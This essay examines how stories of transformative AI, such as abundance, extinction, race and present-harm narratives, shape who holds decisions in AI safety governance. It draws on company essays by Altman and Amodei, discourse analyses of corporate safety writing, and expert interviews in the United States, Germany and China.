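# How Stories of Transformative AI Shape Who Takes Part in AI Safety Governance

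## The stories, the decisions and the degrees of taking part

AI safety governance is the set of decisions, rules and bodies that determine which risks of artificial intelligence developers test for, which models they release, and who may stop them. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote of helping the whole world gain AI's benefits at less risk. He called the company's steps "voluntary and unilateral", and nobody outside the company had a vote on them.

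People who build, regulate or write about AI tell stories about how it will remake the world. Such a story, or narrative of transformative AI, describes where history is heading, what is at stake and who the actors are. Researchers ask how far these stories help determine whose knowledge counts as expertise, who is invited to take part, who decides, and what reasons everyone else is given for staying out.

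Transformative AI means AI that would change society on the scale of the industrial revolution or beyond. Because the definition is based on effects, a system could qualify while remaining poor at many things people do easily. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, and superintelligence means a system that far surpasses people at nearly all of it. Experts disagree on whether and when any of these will arrive, and on exactly how to define them. The US government adopted the term "Super Intelligence" before defining it. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, an executive order of 29 September 2026 directed agencies to use the term in place of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days.

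In the abundance story, AI multiplies wealth, health and freedom. Altman (2026), the chief executive of OpenAI, foresees "widespread flourishing at a level that is currently difficult to imagine" in *Our principles*. In the extinction story, a system smarter than its makers pursues its own goals and kills people or permanently takes control from them. In the race story, a rival company or country will be the first to develop AI that gives a decisive advantage unless one's own side hurries. The present-harm story is about harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers, and the people who tell it regard talk of distant future machines as a distraction.

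*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) sorts the field into three camps: proponents of existential risk, accelerationists (who want to build AI as fast as possible and see regulation as the main danger) and critical AI scholars. It lists geopolitical advantage among the accelerationists' arguments, but people outside that camp tell the race story too. Amodei, who asks for a slowdown, also writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

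### Who holds the decisions

Safety governance consists mostly of four decisions: which risks to test a model for, which test results should stop its training or release, who audits the developer, and what the law requires.

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, largely choose which risks are examined. They run much of their own testing, and a test can only detect what its designers looked for. A company that tests whether a model helps with chemical weapons, for example, learns nothing about bias in hiring. Standards bodies also influence this choice where a law relies on their standards. In the European Union, CEN and CENELEC draft the technical standards that makers of high-risk systems can use to show that they comply with the AI Act.

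Developers also mostly decide when to stop. OpenAI halted the rollout of its model GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future ones. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, 60 to 90 days, when the new model is much more capable than the last, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.

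Even the measure used to set thresholds may come from a company. OpenAI proposes to set them partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next word of a text. The formula is perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log p(wᵢ)), where p(wᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the i-th of N words after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the figure is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning, Diario TI reports. OpenAI's numbers also come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot check them.

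Employees of AI companies see more than outsiders do, and some are alarmed. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who believe that the gap between AI's power and human control is widening dangerously fast. Management may or may not act on such fears.

Auditors get access when a developer grants it. Anthropic invited METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, to review internal data and interview staff. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR could publish that estimate, but nothing in the reported arrangement let it slow development. The voluntary accord that Donald Trump and technology executives signed at the White House in September 2026 commits companies to an outside auditor, but Business Standard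 notes that it does not establish a common auditor appointed by the government.

Governments make the law, and they differ in how they use it. The EU's AI Act classifies systems by area of use and sets duties according to risk. In the United States, the executive has proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws and create no new regulatory body. This account of the proposal relies on AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, a machine-generated summary that an editor has not yet reviewed. The proposal had not become law by July 2026.

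### Being informed, being consulted, deciding

"Participation" can mean being informed, being consulted or sharing in making a decision. People who are informed learn what a developer or government has done or plans to do. People who are consulted can respond, but the decision-maker is free to ignore what they say. Only people who share in making the decision can change or block it.

OpenAI has promised to give the public information by publishing its perplexity figures. The EU held a consultation on its draft AI Act, though lawmakers still decided the text. Oldenburg and Papyshev recount that one scholar, Bakiner, analysed 302 papers sent in response to the draft by companies, civil society (organised groups outside government and business, such as unions and rights groups) and others. Most examples of shared decisions over frontier models are still proposals. In *The Last Vote*, Sahoo and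 Chhawacharia (2025) call for "binding co-governance" of high-risk applications, under which stakeholder groups could veto a deployment and bring appeals.

The scale goes back to Sherry Arnstein's article *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), which ranked the ways American urban programmes involved residents on a ladder of eight rungs. She did not count the bottom two, manipulation and therapy, as participation. She classed the next three (informing, consultation and placation) as tokenism. The top three were partnership, delegated power and citizen control. The three degrees condense this ladder and keep its central distinction between having a voice and having power.

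Arnstein's term "tokenism" is perhaps too harsh for consultation. A well-argued submission can change a draft, and an elected legislature has a legitimate claim to make the final decision. But the term is a fair warning against treating the number of people at a hearing as proof of democracy.

Sahoo and Chhawacharia also tie the degree of participation to the level of risk, proposing public comment for low-risk uses, citizen panels for medium-risk ones and shared authority for high-risk ones. Current practice at the frontier looks closer to the reverse, since the public mostly just receives information about the models that developers themselves call most dangerous. The proposal's obvious weakness, which they concede, is that it lacks a clear method for finding representatives whom an affected community would accept.

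### How a vision gains force

Scholars of science and technology use the term "sociotechnical imaginary" for a story that influences budgets rather than only circulating. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim define these imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people think science and technology can bring about. The definition excludes private hopes and speeches that no institution backs. In *Negotiating the future of AI*, Richter (2026) distinguishes imaginaries from narratives because imaginaries include state interventions, corporate strategies and funded infrastructure as well as talk.

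Jasanoff and Kim developed the idea by studying nuclear power. *Containing the Atom* (2009) compares the United States, where the state presented itself as the responsible regulator of a technology that might run out of control, with South Korea, where nuclear power stood for national development and the state set out to build the capability. The two countries then responded differently to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and to anti-nuclear movements. One can infer that these views of nuclear power also affect participation. A critic can demand a hearing on whether the state has contained the danger if it has promised to do so, but risks looking like an opponent of the nation if a reactor stands for the nation's rise.

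*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) extends the concept to AI companies, which can perform a vision in public much as a ministry can but are not accountable to voters for it. Barkett stresses that a settled imaginary makes one future look necessary. A slower pace or different institutions no longer come up as options, so nobody has to argue against them.

The performance may differ from what people inside an institution believe. Richter's project interviewed 40 experts in the United States, Germany and China in 2022 and 2023. One of them, a corporate speechwriter, had a polished "vision of AI everywhere". A week earlier, a colleague from the same company had said off the record that AI was "a running joke" among critics inside and outside the industry. Richter therefore treats imaginaries as multiple and as negotiated among companies, officials, journalists and campaigners.

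The sociology of expectations explains this process in more detail. A promise about what a technology will do attracts investment, talent and legitimacy, which make the technology more likely to do it. Amodei describes a version of this in recruiting. He writes that many candidates joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice. He asked them to tell the companies they had turned down, and those companies "almost without fail" then took more interest in the practice. The process can also trap those who started it. Oldenburg and Papyshev summarise a study of Chinese, American, French and German policy documents by Bareis and Katzenbach, who call this "lock-in" because, once the money has been invested, investors require returns and the public expects delivery.

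There are limits to what expectations can bring about. Nuclear power had money, talent and state backing, but it never supplied the electricity "too cheap to meter" that Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted in 1954.

### From story to seat, and the case against

These ideas suggest a chain of causes. A story contains claims about stakes (what the world could win or lose), timing (how long there is to act), rivals (who else is moving) and competence (who understands the matter). Accepting these claims gives people a criterion for who is qualified to judge and who is affected. That criterion then shapes who is invited and who has the right to decide.

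In the race story, the rival is another state, the winner gains power over everyone else, time is short, and competence lies with those who can build the system. A minister who believes this will look for a few executives, engineers and security officials who can act fast and keep secrets. A trade union has no obvious role, since its members appear in the story as people to protect. The present-harm story calls for very different participants, such as someone whom a hiring system wrongly rejected, who knows something about that system that its engineers may not.

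Each link can fail. On 30 November 2026, for example, two broadly similar stories led to different proposals about who should hold power. Within hours of Amodei's essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. Both companies want to keep building more capable AI, and both want developers to demonstrate safeguards before crossing certain thresholds. But as Diario TI points out, they differ over who decides. Altman and Brockman hold that society must choose how far AI should surpass people, yet they propose standards that laboratories would agree among themselves, without naming a verifier or stating a penalty. Amodei wants a law under which public agencies or licensed testers could block training or deployment.

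Each link also needs its own evidence. A close reading can establish which claims a text contains. It takes other evidence to show that an official believed a claim, and more still to show that the official left a union off a guest list because of it. Neither the text nor the guest list establishes what the storyteller hopes to gain.

A simpler explanation is that stories have almost no effect on who decides. Companies decide because they own the models and the computers, governments decide because they can give orders, and each then tells the story that suits its position. This explanation has a lot in its favor. Almost nobody outside a few firms can see what the newest systems do. Anthropic had raised $81 billion in its stock market debut eleven days before Amodei announced the delay. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so restraint may not be bad for business, although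 one day's price movement can have many causes. Critics have financial ties too. Richter's interviewees described universities that depend partly on technology philanthropy and people who move back and forth between academia, campaign groups and industry.

Barkett accepts that talk of inevitability can support a company's valuation and that humanitarian language can help manage the risk of regulation, but finds the explanation incomplete. Barkett argues that a chief executive who writes as the steward of humanity's future helps to create that role, and only then has its interests to defend. The argument is so far unproven. It rests on a close reading of two essays, and Barkett acknowledges that this method cannot show how audiences received them.

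The two explanations make different predictions. If money, access and state power settle who takes part, a new story from the same owners should not change who has a seat, and outsiders should gain a vote only when they gain leverage, such as a law or a strike. If stories have an independent effect, institutions with similar resources should invite different people when they hold different accounts of the danger. The announcements of 30 November fit each prediction in part. Two rich companies with comparable technical access proposed different deciders, which their resources alone would not predict, but those resources explain very well why each company kept making its own decisions in the meantime. The sociology of expectations makes the two explanations harder to separate, because an early story can attract the money that later secures a seat.

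## Whom each story puts in charge

Close reading can show who makes the decisions in a story, who only gains or suffers from them, and who never appears.

### Three manifestos

Oldenburg and Papyshev chose one text for each of their three camps. For existential risk, they chose *The Problem* (2025) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. For accelerationism, a camp with few formal organisations, they chose *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. For critical AI scholarship, they chose the research philosophy that the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) issued in 2022.

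They compared the texts on four dimensions. On the vision of the future, they asked whether AI appears as a solution, a threat or an aid to progress. On social order, they asked who wins, who loses and which values count. On science and technology, they asked whether AI continues earlier progress or breaks with it. On agency, they asked who, if anyone, can still change course.

MIRI expects superintelligent systems to pursue their own goals and destroy humanity, directly or as a side effect. A government, army or laboratory that controlled such a system would gain great power for a while, but the system would hold that power in the long run. MIRI accuses the laboratories and the research community of not taking the problem seriously. It wants an international "off switch", a coordinated ability to halt development.

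Andreessen believes that "everything good is downstream of growth" and that only technology can supply growth without limit. His heroes are the "builders" (entrepreneurs and technologists), and he treats regulators and sceptics as obstacles to them. He would leave decisions to the market, which he regards as a form of intelligence and as the way people take care of strangers. Ordinary people take part by buying or declining to buy, selling, investing or founding companies, but nobody consults them about whether a product should exist.

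DAIR wants community collaborators to help choose the research problem, design the study, carry it out and publish it, and it wants researchers to pay them for that work. It also defends the right to refuse to build a harmful system even when it is technically feasible. This approach would give the people its research concerns a share of the decision, the highest of the three degrees of participation.

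| | MIRI, *The Problem* | Andreessen, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* | DAIR, research philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The future | Superintelligence destroys humanity unless governments halt or strictly limit its development | Technology and free markets produce ever greater abundance | Technology serves marginalised communities, which can also reject it |
| Who wins and who loses | Whoever controls the systems gains briefly; all of humanity loses if the systems pursue their own goals | Builders lead and growth benefits everyone; regulation and stagnation hold everyone back | Elites keep winning if nothing changes; marginalised people keep losing |
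| Who should decide | Governments acting together, with technical experts | Entrepreneurs, investors and customers, through markets | Affected communities, together with researchers |
| Who has no role | The wider public, except as people to protect | Regulators, sceptics and ethicists, except as obstacles | Companies and experts who answer only to market demand |

The bottom row relies most on interpretation, because few people say whom they would ignore. Who decides under MIRI's proposal is also partly an inference. Oldenburg and Papyshev write that the proposal "implicitly" favours technocratic control. But a halt would require governments to act, and voters can remove some governments. Giving elected governments an off switch might well give the public more say than it has now, when developers mostly decide whether to stop.

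The texts also belong to different genres, which exaggerates the contrast. DAIR was setting out how to conduct research, and a rule that collaborators must help design a study doesn't determine who should license a frontier model. MIRI was describing a danger, and Andreessen was rallying supporters. It would be fairer to compare what each camp wants in a particular law.

One text per camp is thin evidence about a camp. Oldenburg and Papyshev call their analysis a snapshot, and their own policy examples show how much it leaves out. A 2025 executive order in the United States combines Andreessen's hostility to regulation with a national drive for leadership in AI, which departs from the free market of his manifesto. The UK's AI Security Institute draws on two of the camps by studying loss of control alongside bias and "societal resilience". Oldenburg and Papyshev also do not know whether such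 ideas reach policymakers through lobbying, the press or some other route. They criticize all three camps for treating the future as largely fixed. The comparison does show that people who agree that AI will transform society can still give control of it to very different groups.

### Four moves in two essays

None of those three writers builds frontier models, but Barkett turned to two people whose companies do. Sam Altman published *The Intelligence Age*, about a thousand words long, on 23 September 2024. Dario Amodei followed in October with *Machines of Loving Grace*, which is about ten times longer. Both essays describe the future of civilisation to a general audience.

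Barkett used critical discourse analysis, a way of studying how wording, emphasis and omission build authority. Altman writes in short declarations and Amodei in careful, hedged argument, so features their essays share are unlikely to come from personal style. Barkett identified four rhetorical operations in both essays.

**Self-exemption** means rejecting the role of prophet and then taking it up. Amodei opens by explaining that he had said little about AI's benefits because he wanted to concentrate on risks, where he thought he had more influence, and to avoid sounding like a propagandist, a visionary or a science fiction writer. He dislikes leaders who talk about the future "like a prophet leading their people to salvation". Then he predicts the end of most cancers, a doubled human lifespan, cures for most mental illness and a lasting victory for liberal democracy. Barkett argues that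 the disclaimer makes the prophecy more believable, though he does not accuse Amodei of bad faith.

The evidence from Altman is much weaker. Barkett relies on one sentence, in which Altman concedes that the new age brings very serious challenges. That sentence fits better under acknowledging risk, which Barkett treats as a separate operation, because Altman admits a risk in it without refusing to be a prophet. So Barkett has shown self-exemption in only one of the two essays.

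**Teleological naturalization** means presenting the outcome of particular choices as history's natural destination. Altman lists the Stone Age, the Agricultural Age and the Industrial Age, then writes that "the path to the Intelligence Age is paved with compute, energy, and human will". He sums up decades of research as "deep learning worked", leaving out the investors who paid for it and the rival methods that lost. Amodei makes a similar claim about politics, arguing that simple moral intuitions lead towards democracy and the rule of law, that "this is where humanity was already headed", and that AI can get it there sooner.

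According to Barkett, an opponent of Altman's future looks out of date, while an opponent of Amodei's looks morally mistaken. Both essays still leave some room for choice. Altman's path requires "human will", and Amodei claims only a statistical tendency and expects a fight. Barkett notices Amodei's caution but thinks the surrounding optimism overwhelms it.

**Qualified acknowledgment** means conceding a risk without changing the plan. Altman writes, "It will not be an entirely positive story, but the upside is so tremendous" that people owe it to themselves to work out how to handle the risks. On jobs, he writes that nobody today wishes to be a lamplighter, and that a lamplighter who saw the present would find its prosperity unimaginable. This comparison makes a worker who fears for her job seem merely short-sighted, and it leaves out who will pay her rent in the meantime.

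Amodei takes constraints more seriously. He names five things that could limit what intelligence achieves: the slowness of the physical world, missing data, the inherent complexity of some problems, human institutions and the laws of physics. His central guess is that AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years, a tenfold speed-up, and he entertains the possibility of a thousand years in the same period. Barkett accepts that the five factors are a real attempt at analysis, but objects that the figures look calculated when they are guesses.

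A story conveys **implicit indispensability** when it makes a company seem necessary without arguing that it is. Barkett points to the word "we", which shifts from meaning humanity to meaning the company without notice, and to problems that only the company's kind of technology appears able to solve. Neither essay names another institution that might lead the work or discusses revenue, competitors or obligations to investors. Amodei mentions Anthropic twice in about ten thousand words and closes with "We have the opportunity to play some small role in making it real". This modesty is hard to take at face value because he heads a company that is trying to build the technology.

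These stories also assign authority in two less direct ways. The author's closeness to the technology serves as a credential for predicting how it will affect everyone else. Delay is presented as prolonging the suffering of sick and poor people, so critics have to justify delay while the companies no longer have to justify going ahead. Sociologists of science call this kind of projection a "vanguard vision", in which the people closest to a technology claim the authority to say which futures are possible and which are desirable.

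Together, these operations concern competence and stakes, two of the claims a story uses to define who is qualified. Neither man explicitly asks to make the decisions. But a reader who accepts that the future is coming, that its risks are manageable and that only a few firms can bring it about has little reason to look for another decision-maker.

### The poor as beneficiaries

People in poor countries feature prominently in both essays. Amodei suggests that AI could raise incomes in sub-Saharan Africa to China's present level within a decade. Altman wants to put AI "into the hands of as many people as possible". Barkett objects that these people are the humanitarian reason for building AI but have no say in what developers build, how fast, or which risks are acceptable. He borrows the scholar Sabelo Ndlovu-Gatsheni's distinction between people whom others study and describe, and people whose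 own knowledge counts.

Taken literally, the complaint proves little. Two American executives wrote their own essays, which is normal, and they did not need to consult anyone to know that parents want their children to survive malaria. The complaint has more force where gaining a benefit means accepting a risk. Reasonable people will disagree about how much danger of catastrophe to accept for a cure that arrives five years sooner, or whether a health ministry should depend on a foreign company's model. A promise to share the benefits does not determine who gets to decide these questions.

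Barkett also claims that publics in the global South put more weight on precaution, fairness and local control than AI developers do, but his support for this is poor. One of the two works he cites is Jasanoff and Kim's comparison of nuclear policy in the United States and South Korea, which did not measure anyone's views of AI. People in the global South might want more caution than Altman does, or they might want him to move faster. Barkett's argument for including them does not depend on which is true, so he would do better to leave the claim out.

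### A test on a later essay

Barkett derived the four categories from two essays, so those essays naturally fit them. A better test is a text Barkett did not use, such as *The Gentle Singularity*, in which Altman (2025) returned to the same theme on 10 June 2025. The singularity is the idea that AI will surpass human intelligence and then keep accelerating. Fortune (2026) traces the term's popularity to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who predicted in 2005 that AI would reach human level around 2029 and that people and computers would essentially merge around 2045.

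The clearest pattern is naturalization, or presenting AI development as a natural event. Altman begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, and nothing that crosses it can return. Altman describes the takeoff as if it started by itself, without a board that approved the spending or a government that allowed it. If there is no way back, it makes little sense to ask who should decide whether to go on.

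Indispensability also holds, and it is now explicit. Altman writes of OpenAI that "before anything else, we are a superintelligence research company". In 2024 the company stayed in the background, but here he presents it as the builder. By Barkett's own reasoning, this should make its authority easier to challenge, because readers can see that it has an interest in the outcome. However, the phrase "research company" leaves out that OpenAI is a business with investors.

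The essay still acknowledges risk in much the same way. It concedes that whole classes of jobs will disappear, but answers that the world will be getting richer fast enough to try policies it could not afford before. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) describes the central thesis as "AI is all upside". That slightly overstates the essay's optimism, since it admits there will be job losses, but this admission does not change its plan.

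Altman does not disown prophecy when he announces that the takeoff has started. In the next sentence, he finds the approach of superintelligence "much less weird than it seems like it should be". This makes an extraordinary claim feel ordinary, as does the word "gentle" in the title. The technique differs from a disclaimer and may be more persuasive.

Two of the four operations hold as Barkett describes them, one holds in an altered form, and one does not hold. The same man wrote the 2024 and 2025 essays, so even the operations that hold could reflect his habits rather than the position of AI companies in general. His habits have lasted. By July 2026, Fortune reports, he was thinking about what comes after superintelligence, as though its arrival were settled.

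Barkett could not address how readers take such texts, but the responses to the essay offer some evidence. Ars Technica puts the readership at nearly 600,000. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, reports a heated debate on social media over the claim that AI had begun to improve itself. The blogger thezvi, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, thanked Altman for publishing his thoughts and then attacked him for trying to convince people that everything would be fine. A friendlier newsletter post, *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, called the essay serious but also noted that it was meant to persuade. These reactions show that a vision of this kind can be widely read without being widely accepted, though they come from people who write about AI for a living or something close to it, and a busy legislator may read less sceptically.

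### Investors, hedging and imitation

Barkett addresses three simpler explanations for the two 2024 essays. One is that they are signals to investors and regulators. If that is all they are, disclosure rules might be enough. But if the companies' position keeps producing such stories, he argues, the better remedy is a forum where companies must appear as commercial actors and defend their interests as such.

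Another explanation is that Amodei's disclaimers are ordinary hedging. Barkett sensibly proposes that real hedging should narrow the claims that follow or introduce genuine alternatives, and he finds that Amodei's opening disclaimers do neither. That seems right about the opening but unfair to the essay as a whole. Some of the essay's caution passes Barkett's test, because the five limiting factors put bounds on how much intelligence can achieve and how quickly, and a reader could use them to argue for a smaller number than Amodei's.

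Imitation is harder to dismiss as an explanation. The essays appeared within weeks of each other, and Amodei had been a senior researcher at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic. Companies in a young industry can also gain by telling similar stories, since each story makes the whole field look more credible. Barkett replies that the two companies compete, have different cultures and have every reason to sound different, yet their essays share a structure despite their different styles. He claims only that this makes imitation less plausible as a complete explanation.

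Two essays cannot support a much stronger claim than that. Optimistic writing about technology often recounts a history of progress, concedes some problems and uses "we", whoever the author is. To find out whether the companies' position adds anything, Barkett would need to compare these essays with similar ones by people who do not run AI companies, but he makes no such comparison. He argues that no other firm occupies quite the same position as OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this makes his claim narrower and easier to defend. It also means that the claim has not yet been tested against a case that could disprove it. He recommends studying Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI next.

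Amodei's later writing counts against the stronger version of Barkett's thesis. Barkett writes that alternatives such as a different pace of development "simply do not appear" in these visions, but Amodei argued for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) while running the same company. Leading a frontier AI company may encourage someone to tell a certain story, but it evidently does not force them to.

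### How companies write about safety

Much of what companies publish about the future appears in policy updates, help pages and announcements of new committees rather than in chief executives' essays. In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) analysed 75 documents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They searched each company's website for seven words (harm, responsibility, trust, safety, transparency, accountability and mitigation), collected the top 25 results for each and checked them for relevance. The final set, completed by July 2025, contained 38 updates, 28 opinion or perspective pieces and 9 help or research pages.

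Two of the researchers coded samples separately and compared results to refine their categories, and then one of them coded the whole set. The researchers looked first at what the companies discuss under the heading of safety, and then at how the companies discuss it, including what they omit. Like Barkett, the researchers used critical discourse analysis, but a corpus of 75 documents makes it much harder to base a conclusion on a single selectively chosen sentence.

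De and colleagues' most useful finding is that the companies spread responsibility for preventing harm widely but are vague about accountability, meaning who must explain and answer for harm that has actually happened. The companies give responsibility to themselves, governments, researchers, civil society and users. Users must avoid trusting a system too much, follow the rules on prohibited uses and report problems. De and colleagues searched for the word "responsibility", so it is no surprise that they found a lot of it, but they also searched for "accountability", which makes the vagueness more telling.

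The companies do ask for regulation, within limits. Anthropic wanted rules to be "as surgical as possible". Google advised governments to be cautious about changing liability law and argued that self-regulation, or regulation shared with industry, works best in the vast majority of cases. But Google also wrote that for some uses with transformational effects on society, "to delegate such decisions to companies would be undemocratic". De and colleagues interpret even this as a way of strengthening Google's authority, because it treats outside control as the exception. They have a point that it does, but if a company gains authority both by claiming a decision and by saying it should not make it, nothing the company says could count against their interpretation.

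In these documents, expertise is the companies' main qualification for a say in AI safety. OpenAI wrote in its charter that to address AI's impact on society effectively, it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", and that advocacy alone would not be enough. This makes building the most capable systems a condition for having a say in their safety. When OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee, four board members led it, including Altman. The company's own technical and policy experts supported them, and former officials in cybersecurity and national security advised them. Such people have relevant knowledge of theft, sabotage and military use. The published line-up that De and colleagues describe has no obvious place for a teacher, a nurse or a union official, though the committee's decisions could affect all of them.

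The companies often talk about participation. OpenAI wrote that "everyone who is affected by this technology should have a significant say" in its development. It presented gradual release as a way to bring people into the conversation by letting them try the tools. People do learn from using a product, and their complaints can improve it, but they complain only after the company has decided to release it. This is consultation at most, and De and colleagues are right to worry that talk of collaboration can be mistaken for a share of power.

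Anthropic has compared testing AI to monitoring radiation at nuclear power stations and flight-testing new aircraft. These comparisons make AI seem both dangerous and manageable, and De and colleagues argue that they lend authority to the companies. The comparisons could equally support taking authority away from the companies, though the researchers do not pursue this. An aircraft manufacturer does not have the final say in certifying its own aircraft, and a power company needs a licence to run a reactor. If the comparison holds, AI should have a licensing body too.

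The study has clear limits, most of which are stated in the paper. It covers only three companies' public documents, so it cannot show what employees do in private or whether anybody believed what they read. Company positions have also changed since July 2025. In November 2026, Amodei proposed letting a public agency block a model's training or deployment, which would be a larger intervention than the word "surgical" suggests.

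### Visions outside the companies

Company stories do not seem to settle who is put in charge, since other groups do not simply repeat them. In *Negotiating AI(s) futures*, a chapter of Richter's thesis, Richter, Katzenbach and Zeng (2026) found mixed views when they asked 18 experts in the United States, 12 in Germany and 10 in China about their understanding of AI, their organisations and the future they expected.

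In the United States, government and industry promote a race for global dominance. Industry also presents AI as the key technology of the future and puts Silicon Valley companies at the centre of their own regulation. Academics, campaign groups, journalists and some researchers inside the companies respond that AI is a tool. One interviewee remarked that "a hammer does nothing", meaning that people should answer for what they do with AI.

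The German visions give the state and Europe a larger role. Government bodies, industry associations and some campaign groups want Germany to compete through well-regulated innovation that protects its digital sovereignty (its ability to control its own technology). Industry, its advocacy groups and unions favour cross-border cooperation and find European regulation too general. The vision of AI as a tool under human control started mainly among academics and has since gained support from campaign groups and parts of industry.

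In China, interviewees described AI as a trustworthy solution to problems such as inequality, crime and an ageing population. But they worried that China was struggling as an AI power, and criticised a technology culture focused on quick profits. They looked to the central government to keep the sector safe. Some said companies treat ethics teams as obstacles. Several admired the EU's data protection law, which one called a "perfect protocol".

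These alliances suggest that different kinds of institution can share a story. German unions share a vision with industry, while some German campaign groups join the government in wanting to win a race. Some researchers at American companies side with academic critics. Inviting a union or a campaign group therefore does not guarantee that anyone will challenge the dominant story. It may still bring in different interests and knowledge, which is reason enough to invite them.

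The sample has important gaps. Richter and colleagues list government among the sectors they covered, but their breakdown of interviews has no category for it, so their account of what governments want seems to come largely from other people. In China they interviewed three people from industry and seven academics, but no campaigners or journalists. Chinese journalists agreed to give advice but declined interviews, because speaking to foreign researchers is sensitive for them. The findings on China are also dated. Interviewees lamented that their country had nothing to match ChatGPT, but Richter already reports the breakthroughs of the Chinese company DeepSeek in the conclusion to the thesis.

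Some of the interviews suggest how a story can help people gain access to policymakers. One American expert explained that policymakers mostly fail to understand technical language but are comfortable with economic language. Someone who talks about growth and competition with China will be understood more easily than someone who explains how a particular model fails. Another interviewee wanted more civil society groups included in discussions of regulation, and a third described a problem of "whose work is valued and what kinds of expertise are valued". This is testimony from a few well-placed people, not a record of who got into which meeting, but it addresses how stories affect access, which readings of manifestos and essays cannot show.

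Richter concludes that no single group entirely dominates the debate, even though large technology companies try to influence every part of it. The popularity of the tool vision supports that conclusion, since it spread in two countries despite the more dramatic stories that companies and governments were telling. However, the tool vision doesn't specify which human should be in charge. That person could be a chief executive, a minister, a judge or a job applicant the system has rejected. A German interviewee insisted that "a human has to be in charge and make the final decision", and almost everyone in the debate could agree, including Altman and Brockman, who called their own proposal *People must remain in control of the future*.

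## How the definition of catastrophe selects experts and harms

People who fear extinction from AI often argue that the worst thing AI could do is kill everyone, or at least a very large number of people. They say preventing this matters more than fixing anything else AI does, so government officials should listen first to the people who study how it could happen.

The middle step depends on expected loss, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of eight million lives. Someone who accepts those numbers will put extinction first even if they think it very unlikely. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) quotes two prominent scientists who ranked the dangers in this order in 2023. When an interviewer asked Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, about dangers such as biometric surveillance,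 he said that "once we're all extinct, you know, all these other issues cease to even matter". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called replacement by much smarter machines a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination.

Tegmark is right if extinction happens. But if the risk is one in a thousand, people survive in the other 999 cases and have to live with whatever surveillance they allowed in the meantime. And someone who ranks extinction first still needs a reason to trust one group over another to assess the risk.

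One reason is an old idea that the danger comes from what a machine can do, however people use it. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* cites a 1960 warning by Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, that as machines became more efficient, the catastrophe of their dominance "comes nearer and nearer". On this view, the obvious people to consult are those who study machines. A nurse who has watched a hospital algorithm misjudge patients knows how it works in use, but that knowledge seems irrelevant.

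Expertise in preventing an AI-caused extinction is also hard to judge because none has ever happened. No one has a record of stopping machines from taking over that compares to a surgeon's record of patients who lived or died. Microbiologists and computer security specialists do have records in their parts of the subject. For loss of control, officials have to rely largely on reputation, which comes mostly from other people in the field.

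### How newcomers become experts

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe people working on AI safety as an epistemic community, a network whose members share values and ways of producing knowledge. They analyse how the community sustains itself through web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

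To show how someone enters it, they imagine a computer science student at an American university. The student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book about machines more intelligent than people, and finds online forums debating AI and humanity's future. Those discussions lead the student to a career in reducing AI risk and a job building language models, while reading safety papers from the forums in spare time. Eventually the student notices that the same community influences companies, universities, journalists and policymakers. Because the student is invented, the example doesn't show how many people take this path, but it shows how one set of people can supply a newcomer's definition of the problem, reading list, job and colleagues.

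A good forum post can build a reputation without a doctorate or a journal article. Forecasters express worries as dates and probabilities that a politician can repeat. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) reports that Senator Chuck Schumer tried to get everyone's "p(doom)", a personal estimate of the probability that AI ends in disaster, at one of his AI forums. Nobody has the data to calculate that number, but people who forecast AI have practice at giving one, while a specialist in biased lending has to answer a question outside her subject or look evasive.

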